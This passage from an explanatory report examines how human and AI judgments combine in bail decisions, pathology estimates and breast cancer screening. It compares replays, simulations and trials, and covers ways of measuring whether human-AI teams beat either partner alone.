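The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, that every case could have ended up in either group, and that a recommendation in one case doesn't influence the next. It also scores each decision only by what the defendant would do if released without a deposit, so it doesn't measure whether bail would have prevented an offence. The PSA's recommendations didn't significantly improve the judges' decisions.

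The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits on its error rate. In the 943 cases decided without the PSA, its recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 195 and more lenient in 89. The outcome needed to check the recommendation is missing only for the 89. Even if the PSA were right about all 89, it would have to be right about more than 53 of the 195 to make fewer errors than the judges. Even with only these limits, the researchers found that its error rate was significantly higher than the judges' for missed court dates and new violent crimes.

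A hospital can run a model on old cases, but as D'Amour points out, nobody can observe what a person would have decided alone in a case they decided with the model's help. The model has already influenced these assisted decisions. Suppose the best weight for the pathologist's unassisted estimates is 0.345, but the hospital applies it to estimates that she has already moved three tenths of the way to the model's. Her own judgment then gets a weight of only 0.7 × 0.345 ≈ 0.24. In the earlier example, this raises the mean squared error only slightly, from 50.2 to 51.4, but the increase grows as she relies more on the model.

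### Who gains from a better average

The average loss can fall while some patients get worse decisions. In the disease-grading scenario where doctors and the algorithm did better together than either did alone, the doctors' loss on type 1 patients fell from 1.15 to 0.44 once they used the algorithm, but their loss on type 2 patients rose from 0.35 to 0.46.

Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, a team that beats both partners overall can't also beat the unaided human on every type of case. On each type, the team's loss lies between the human's and the algorithm's. The team can therefore beat the algorithm overall only if the human is better on some type, and on that type the team can't beat the human.

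This result depends on the assumption that the team's loss always lies between its partners' losses. Even under that assumption, patients of that type do worse only if the human's weight for them is below 1. If doctors had decided all type 2 cases alone, those patients' loss would have stayed at 0.35.

Without that assumption, everyone can gain. In the earlier example with two types of tumour sample, averaging the pathologist's estimates with the model's reduced the mean squared error from 144 on one type and 36 on the other to 28.8 on both.

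Combining human and algorithmic decisions can also either reduce or increase inequality. In the disease-grading scenario, the gap between the two types of patient shrank from 0.80 under the doctors to 0.02 under the team, partly because type 2 patients did worse. In another of the paper's examples, the team beat both partners but had a wider gap than either. A hospital that records only the average would miss these effects.

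### When one partner changes

A weight fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next. Suppose the supplier replaces the pathologist's model with one whose errors have a spread of 5 percentage points instead of 8, and the error correlation stays at 0.3. The pathologist's best weight falls from 0.345 to 0.105. The pathologist's input would still reduce error at the new weight, but if the hospital keeps the old one, its combined estimates have a mean squared error of 29.4, compared with 25 for the new model alone.

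Models can improve a lot in a short time. Margondai and colleagues describe GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model 39%. About a year later, the best model scored about 88%. They find that models have often gone from well below experts to level with them or better in one to two years. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. Benchmarks can exaggerate progress, since models may have seen some questions in training, and a hospital's diagnostic software may change more slowly. Even so, a weight based on five years of records could easily reflect the errors of a model that is no longer in use.

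Human performance can change too. In one study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. Margondai and colleagues call this evidence contested because it covers only 19 doctors and the patients differed between the two periods.

One response is to update the weights after every case. In a method called randomised weighted majority, the human and the model each start with a score of 1. Whenever one of them is wrong, the hospital multiplies that partner's score by a fixed factor, such as 0.9. It chooses whom to follow at random, in proportion to the scores. For two partners and a factor of 0.9,

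expected errors ≤ 1.05 × (better partner's errors) + 7

If the better partner is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the hospital should expect at most about 218 errors, whatever order the cases come in. It doesn't need to know beforehand which partner is better. But the guarantee only limits how many more errors the hospital makes than the better partner, so it doesn't ensure complementarity.

The method can also be slow to adjust to a new model. Suppose that over 1,000 cases the doctor made 200 errors and the old model made 250. The model's score is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of the doctor's. If a new version is wrong only 10% of the time and the doctor is still wrong 20% of the time, the model's score will take about 500 more cases to match the doctor's. The hospital should therefore reset the scores when the supplier changes the model, which adds at most about seven expected errors.

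Updating also requires the human judgment, the algorithmic judgment and the true outcome for every case, soon enough to affect later decisions. A court that sees outcomes only for released defendants would never update on the people it jailed, so frequent updating doesn't solve the problem of selective labels.

### What to record

An organisation that wanted to settle these questions for its own cases would need to record more than decisions and outcomes.

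| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The person's judgment and intended action before seeing the model's output | Separates unaided from assisted decisions |
| The model's output and version number | Shows when a weight is out of date |
| The final decision and the action taken | Shows which outcomes are missing, and why |
| A direct measure of the outcome for a random sample of cases | Reveals the errors in a proxy |
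| The type of case and relevant patient groups | Shows who does worse when the average improves |
| The cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, agreed beforehand | Stops people choosing the cost that favours their preferred partner |

Missing outcomes remain the hardest data to obtain. A bank could approve a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. With 2,000 refusals a year, that gives 100 loans, enough to estimate the share of refused applicants who would repay to within about ten percentage points. The bank would have to accept some extra defaults to get this information. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve its records, and a hospital can't withhold treatment from patients who clearly need it. Courts and hospitals could randomise only close calls, where either decision would be defensible, so they would still know little about other cases.

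## Whether simulations predict how a deployed team performs

Even a hospital with good records has to choose a strategy for reading scans before it has tried any. It could let the model decide alone, send some scans to a doctor, average the model's and doctor's judgments, or pay for a second reader. Testing each strategy on real patients takes years and may harm some of them, so researchers usually compare strategies by simulation first.

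### Three kinds of simulation

The easiest simulations to run use invented data. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compares three ways of reading mammograms on a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, and Rastogi and colleagues also use artificial cases. The researcher chooses how often people and models err and how their errors are related, then calculates the consequences. This can show which conditions favour a strategy, but not whether a particular hospital meets them.

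In a replay, the hospital takes judgments that people made on real cases without the model, runs the model on the same cases, and applies a new combining rule to both. The cases, outcomes and human judgments stay as recorded, and only the rule changes. Berger and colleagues tested their tie-breaker this way.

Researchers can also simulate the people, using a program that reacts to the model's output as a user might. The program can be a formula fitted to past behaviour, such as one built on Berger and colleagues' switching rates, or a language model instructed to act as a radiologist. Unlike recorded judgments, simulated ones can change when the advice changes. But how they change is an assumption, and the results hold only if real people react the same way.

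### A replay of 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old scans. Two doctors read each one separately, without a model, and the hospital later learned which patients had the disease. It runs the model on all the scans and writes down four rules before looking at the outcomes:

- Model alone: the model's answer stands.
- Deferral: the first doctor decides the blurred scans and the model decides the clear ones.
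- Averaging: the hospital averages the first doctor's probability and the model's, and answers yes above 50%.
- Second reader: if the first doctor and the model disagree, the second doctor's answer decides.

It then sorts the scans by who was right and counts the correct answers under each rule. The figures are invented, but the second doctor does about as well in disagreements as the tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' data.

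| Scans | Number | Model alone | Deferral | Averaging | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 660 | 660 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, only the model right | 130 | 130 | 130 | 90 | 95 |
| Clear, only the doctor right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 30 |
| Blurred, only the model right | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 28 |
| Blurred, only the doctor right | 70 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 33 |
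| Total right | 1,000 | 830 | 860 | 855 | 846 |

The first doctor alone is right 790 times, so every rule beats her. Deferral corrects 70 of the model's errors but introduces 40 new ones, for a lead of 30 scans. The standard error of that difference is about √(70 + 40), or 10 scans, so the lead is probably real. Deferral's lead of five over averaging could easily be chance, because the two rules score differently on 115 scans. Deferral also needs a doctor only for the blurred scans, while averaging needs 1,000 human readings and the second-reader rule needs 1,300.

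These simulations assume that people would judge the same way once the model is present. This hardly matters when the model decides alone. Under deferral, the doctor would read only blurred scans all day, and might tire or improve. A second doctor who knows that every scan on her list has caused a disagreement might look harder, or start recalling every patient. A doctor who knows that the hospital will average her probability with the model's could say 95% when she means 80%, to sway the decision. If the first doctor sees the model's answer before she decides, the simulation has no recorded judgments of that kind to replay.

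### Breast screening as a check

Breast screening is a good test of replays because many programmes outside the United States already have two people read every mammogram. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* describes an early example by McKinney and colleagues, who simulated using an AI in British double reading, where a third reviewer settles disagreements. In a later simulation, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the number of readings fell by about half and the share of women recalled for further tests stayed level or fell. Similar simulations cited in that paper also cut readings by up to half, but sensitivity to cancer was lower in some and higher in others.

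Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replaced one of the two original readers with Google's AI system in the past records of 115,973 British women. Cancer detection rose by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, at sites that review every recall. Total reading time fell by 32%, although the number of arbitrations, in which further readers settle a case, rose by 60%. The time estimate assumes that one arbitration takes as long as five readings. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading, so the saving is a fairly safe prediction.

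Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same version of the system but had 22 real readers arbitrate. Some of the women were apparently also in Kelly and colleagues' study, since one centre in each study has exactly the same numbers of the three kinds of cancer below. Interval cancers are those that cause symptoms between screenings, and next-round cancers are those found at the next screening three years later. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

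| Cancers | Number | Flagged by either of two people | Flagged by a person or the AI | Recalled after arbitration, two people | Recalled after arbitration, person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at this screening | 352 | 352 | 349 | 326 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 44 | 8 | 12 |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 80 | 13 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 473 | 347 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the person and the AI flagged 70 more cancers than two people did. After arbitration, they had detected nine more, or 7.8 per 1,000 compared with 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates of flagged cancers before arbitration were 10.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 8.8 without it, very close to the replay's 10.2 and 8.7. The replay therefore appears to have counted nearly every cancer that either reader flagged, as if arbitrators never overruled a correct recall.

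The arbitrators kept 86% of the cancers that two people had flagged, but only 75% of those that a person or the AI had flagged. If they had kept 73%, using the AI would not have increased the number of cancers detected. So the predicted gain depended almost entirely on a rate that couldn't be estimated from records of people working without the AI.

The arbitrators had some good reasons to overrule the AI. They rejected 93 cancers that it had flagged. Experts had recorded the true location of 84 of these, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. In another 24 it had marked only the cancer. Most of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, and readers often said that these changed their decision. But the readers knew that no patient's care depended on their decisions, so arbitrators in a clinic may behave differently.

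de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, combined live use with replay. They compared 17 workflows on the same 10,889 women in Scotland. In the live part, staff took a second look at 1,345 women whom the AI would have recalled but the usual readers had not. They recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. A replay that treated every AI flag as a recall would have predicted about 24 times too many extra recalls.

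The main workflow paired this live review with a simulated step, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both saw no reason for a recall. It found 10.4% more cancers and needed up to 31% fewer readings, assuming one arbitrator for each extra review. With three arbitrators, the saving falls to 19%. De Vries and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed in their simulations that readers perform equally well when their workload changes.

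Results from working programmes allow a wider comparison. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that de Vries and colleagues cite, compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the scans that the AI flagged went to a real consensus meeting. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later results from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that used AI to sort scans and help the people reading them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from AI-supported programmes in Denmark and Germany.

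| Workflow | Kind of evidence | Cancers found | Women recalled | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one reader (Kelly and colleagues) | Replay | +17.7% | – | −32% |
| AI replaces one reader (Warren and colleagues) | Old scans, real arbitration | +2.6% | 4.2% → 3.9% | −34% |
| AI replaces one reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | Prospective study | +4% | −4% | – |
| AI sorts scans and assists (MASAI) | Randomised trial | +29% | no significant rise | −44% |
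| AI-supported reading, Denmark | Routine use | +17% | −20.5% | −33.5% |
| AI-supported reading, Germany | Routine use | +18% | 3.8% → 3.7% | – |

(Warren and colleagues report a 40% saving in reading time, but their own counts give 34% if one arbitration takes as long as five readings.)

The first three rows describe nearly the same workflow. The replay predicted the saving in work well, but its estimate of the additional cancers found was several times too high. Part of that gap arises because the replay counts a cancer as found if the AI flagged it, even if it was confirmed as much as three years later. In a clinic, a flagged cancer is found only if further tests confirm it at the time.

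MASAI differed from the replay in its workflow, software and country. Its software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also advised the radiologists as they read. A replay of unaided judgments leaves out that advice, which may be one reason why MASAI's gain was larger than the replay's. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women had shown a smaller gain, from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers per 1,000, that just missed statistical significance. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues studied another workflow, where the AI handles the scans it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. Because these workflows differ, a forecast for one is of little use in predicting how the others will perform.

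Interval cancers are another reason to be cautious about simulations. The AI flagged 25% of them in Kelly and colleagues' replay, but in MASAI they were only 12% less common with AI, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Replays can also be wrong about the model. Kelly and colleagues later ran their system at 12 screening sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 6.5% of women in the old records, but it initially recalled 11.3% and 12.3% at the two services that run these sites. It still ranked women by risk as accurately as before, but the threshold, chosen on scans from about 2016, was too sensitive for 2023, and the researchers had to reset it after two weeks. Recall rates had already differed by machine in the old records, at 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. A hospital should therefore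 break its replay down by machine before it sets a threshold.

### Simulated people

A simulated user can react to advice, so it can test strategies that a replay can't. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou used data from thousands of interactions to model how people take AI advice, then used that model to choose how confident the AI should appear. This led them to show more confidence than the AI's accuracy justified. When they tested this on hundreds of people in four tasks, the people's final answers improved.

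People often give good advice too little weight, so exaggerating the confidence shown with advice can help, just as exaggerating the estimate can. The test is good evidence that a fitted model can improve a display for similar people doing similar tasks. It is weaker evidence of what happens after months of use, when people may have noticed the exaggeration.

Language models can play users in much longer tasks. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent and up to two simulated colleagues analysed archaeological data. Each team shared files, tools and messages, and submitted one conclusion. An evaluator scored each session from 0 to 1.

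| Team | Usual workspace | With shared notes and required approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Adding colleagues lowered the score unless the team first wrote down who knew what and who had to approve which actions. In one session without this structure, both colleagues commented on the analysis, but a badly chosen criterion still reached the final answer. The clearest result is that structure raised the team's average score from 0.63 to 0.76. Each average has a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so the structured team's lead over the agent alone could be chance.

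The simulated collaborators ran on the same language model as the agent and differed only in their instructions, so they could not know a decisive fact about a case that the agent had no way of learning. Kotalwar and colleagues rely on an earlier report by Shao and colleagues that such simulated collaborators reproduce key patterns in real people's behaviour. Kotalwar and colleagues did not test the new approval system on people, and they call for such tests before anyone uses it where the stakes are high.

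Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published experiment into a program and runs it with language models as the participants. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew well. They reviewed 98 problems the tool had flagged, such as missing or inconsistent details, and rated its value for research at a median of 6 out of 7. These results support using simulated participants to find faults in a study before recruiting anyone. They don't show that the models' answers match people's, and Liu and colleagues say claims about people still need human participants. Earlier research they cite found that simulated answers change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. A hospital could use such a tool to find confusing instructions in a planned trial, but not to estimate how often its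 doctors will accept wrong advice.

### Buying real measurements

Two designs from 2026 spend a limited budget on real measurements. They answer different questions.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, ask whether a team already at work is worth keeping. The employer sees how the team does on each task, but not how the person or the AI would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo therefore repeat a random sample of tasks with a person alone and another with the AI alone. The probability of repeating a task is proportional to

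√(difficulty of predicting the missing result / cost of repeating the task) ÷ (estimated gain − required gain)

with a multiplier for each of the two comparisons that keeps the total within budget. If repeating one task costs four times as much as another and everything else is equal, it gets half the probability. More of the budget goes to whichever comparison is closer to failing. The employer first needs a small pilot in which the person, the AI and the team all do the same tasks.

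For example, suppose a team scores 0.95 on a task and the hospital predicts that the doctor alone would have scored 0.70. The hospital has the doctor repeat the task alone with a probability of 0.2. If the doctor doesn't repeat it, the estimated gain is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. If the doctor repeats it and scores 0.90, the prediction was 0.20 too low. The hospital divides that error by 0.2 to make up for the tasks that weren't repeated, then subtracts the result, 1.00, from 0.25 to get an estimated gain of −0.75. Averaged over the random draw, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.05, which is the true gain of 0.95 − 0.90. A bad prediction therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

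The hospital keeps the team only if it is confident that the team beats both the doctor alone and the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo show why both comparisons matter by reanalysing 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians scored higher on average with AI than without it, but lower than the AI alone. In a coding benchmark, by contrast, the AI alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%.

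The design has been tested only in simulations. When one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, it recognised a good team in 77% of runs, against 65% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is to failing. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, it recognised a good team less often than the standard method (39% against 44%).

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask which AI answers an organisation can release without anyone checking them. One AI writes an answer, another scores it, and the first can revise it for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. Experts then judge a sample of the answers each rule would release. A person handles the unreleased cases, so this is a form of deferral and needs no assumption about how people respond to advice.

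Suppose the organisation tolerates errors in 5% of released answers and accepts a 10% chance of approving a rule that breaks this limit. If it tests only one rule, it needs 45 answers without an error, because a rule that errs 5% of the time has a 0.95⁴⁵ chance, just under 10%, of getting all 45 right. Cho and Sun tested 30 rules at once, which requires a stricter test. In their set-up, 88 answers without an error are enough to approve a rule that allows all ten rounds.

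In a test on questions about financial reports, the AI handled an average of 2.5% of the questions after 1,000 evaluations and 24.2% after 5,000. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases. The AI handled more questions because the extra evaluations made the organisation more likely to be able to approve the same strict rule, not because they improved the answers. The rule was approved in 3 of 30 runs with 1,000 evaluations and in 29 of 30 with 5,000. Rules that trusted several high scores in a row released 77% to 87% of the answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong.

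This test used a corrected answer key in place of real experts, who would sometimes disagree. The guarantee also holds only while both AIs and the mix of questions stay the same, so the process would have to start again after an update from the supplier.

### Changing one assumption until the ranking flips

A hospital that can't yet afford such measurements can at least find out which assumption its choice depends on. Take the 1,000 scans again, and suppose the hospital is choosing between deferral, which was right 860 times, and showing the first doctor the model's answer before she decides. Let s be the share of the model's right contradictions that she accepts and u the share of its wrong ones. If she never changes an answer that the model agrees with, the number of right decisions is

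660 + 170·s + 130·(1 − u)

Suppose the hospital expects her to accept 70% of right advice. The last step is to raise u until advice stops winning.

| Wrong advice accepted (u) | Right with advice | Right with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 896 | 860 |
| 20% | 883 | 860 |
| 30% | 870 | 860 |
| 38% | 860 | 860 |
| 50% | 844 | 860 |

The ranking flips when u is about 38%. For other values of s, advice outperforms deferral only if u is below (170·s − 70) / 130. When s is under about 41%, that limit is negative, so deferral performs better even if the doctor never accepts wrong advice.

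The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show how much these shares can vary. The last column shows the result of applying each study's rates to the 1,000 scans.

| Clinicians | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Limit for wrong advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 16% | 9% | below 0 | 805 |
| Heart tracings | 41% | 14% | below 0 | 841 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 36% | 46% | 873 |
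| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% | 52% | 914 |

Deferral is better if the hospital's doctors behave like the first two groups, and advice is better if they behave like the last two. The hospital could not learn which group its doctors resemble by replaying unaided readings. To measure u to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 96 cases in which the model wrongly contradicts the doctor. Such cases make up 13% of these scans, so a pilot of about 740 scans should be enough.
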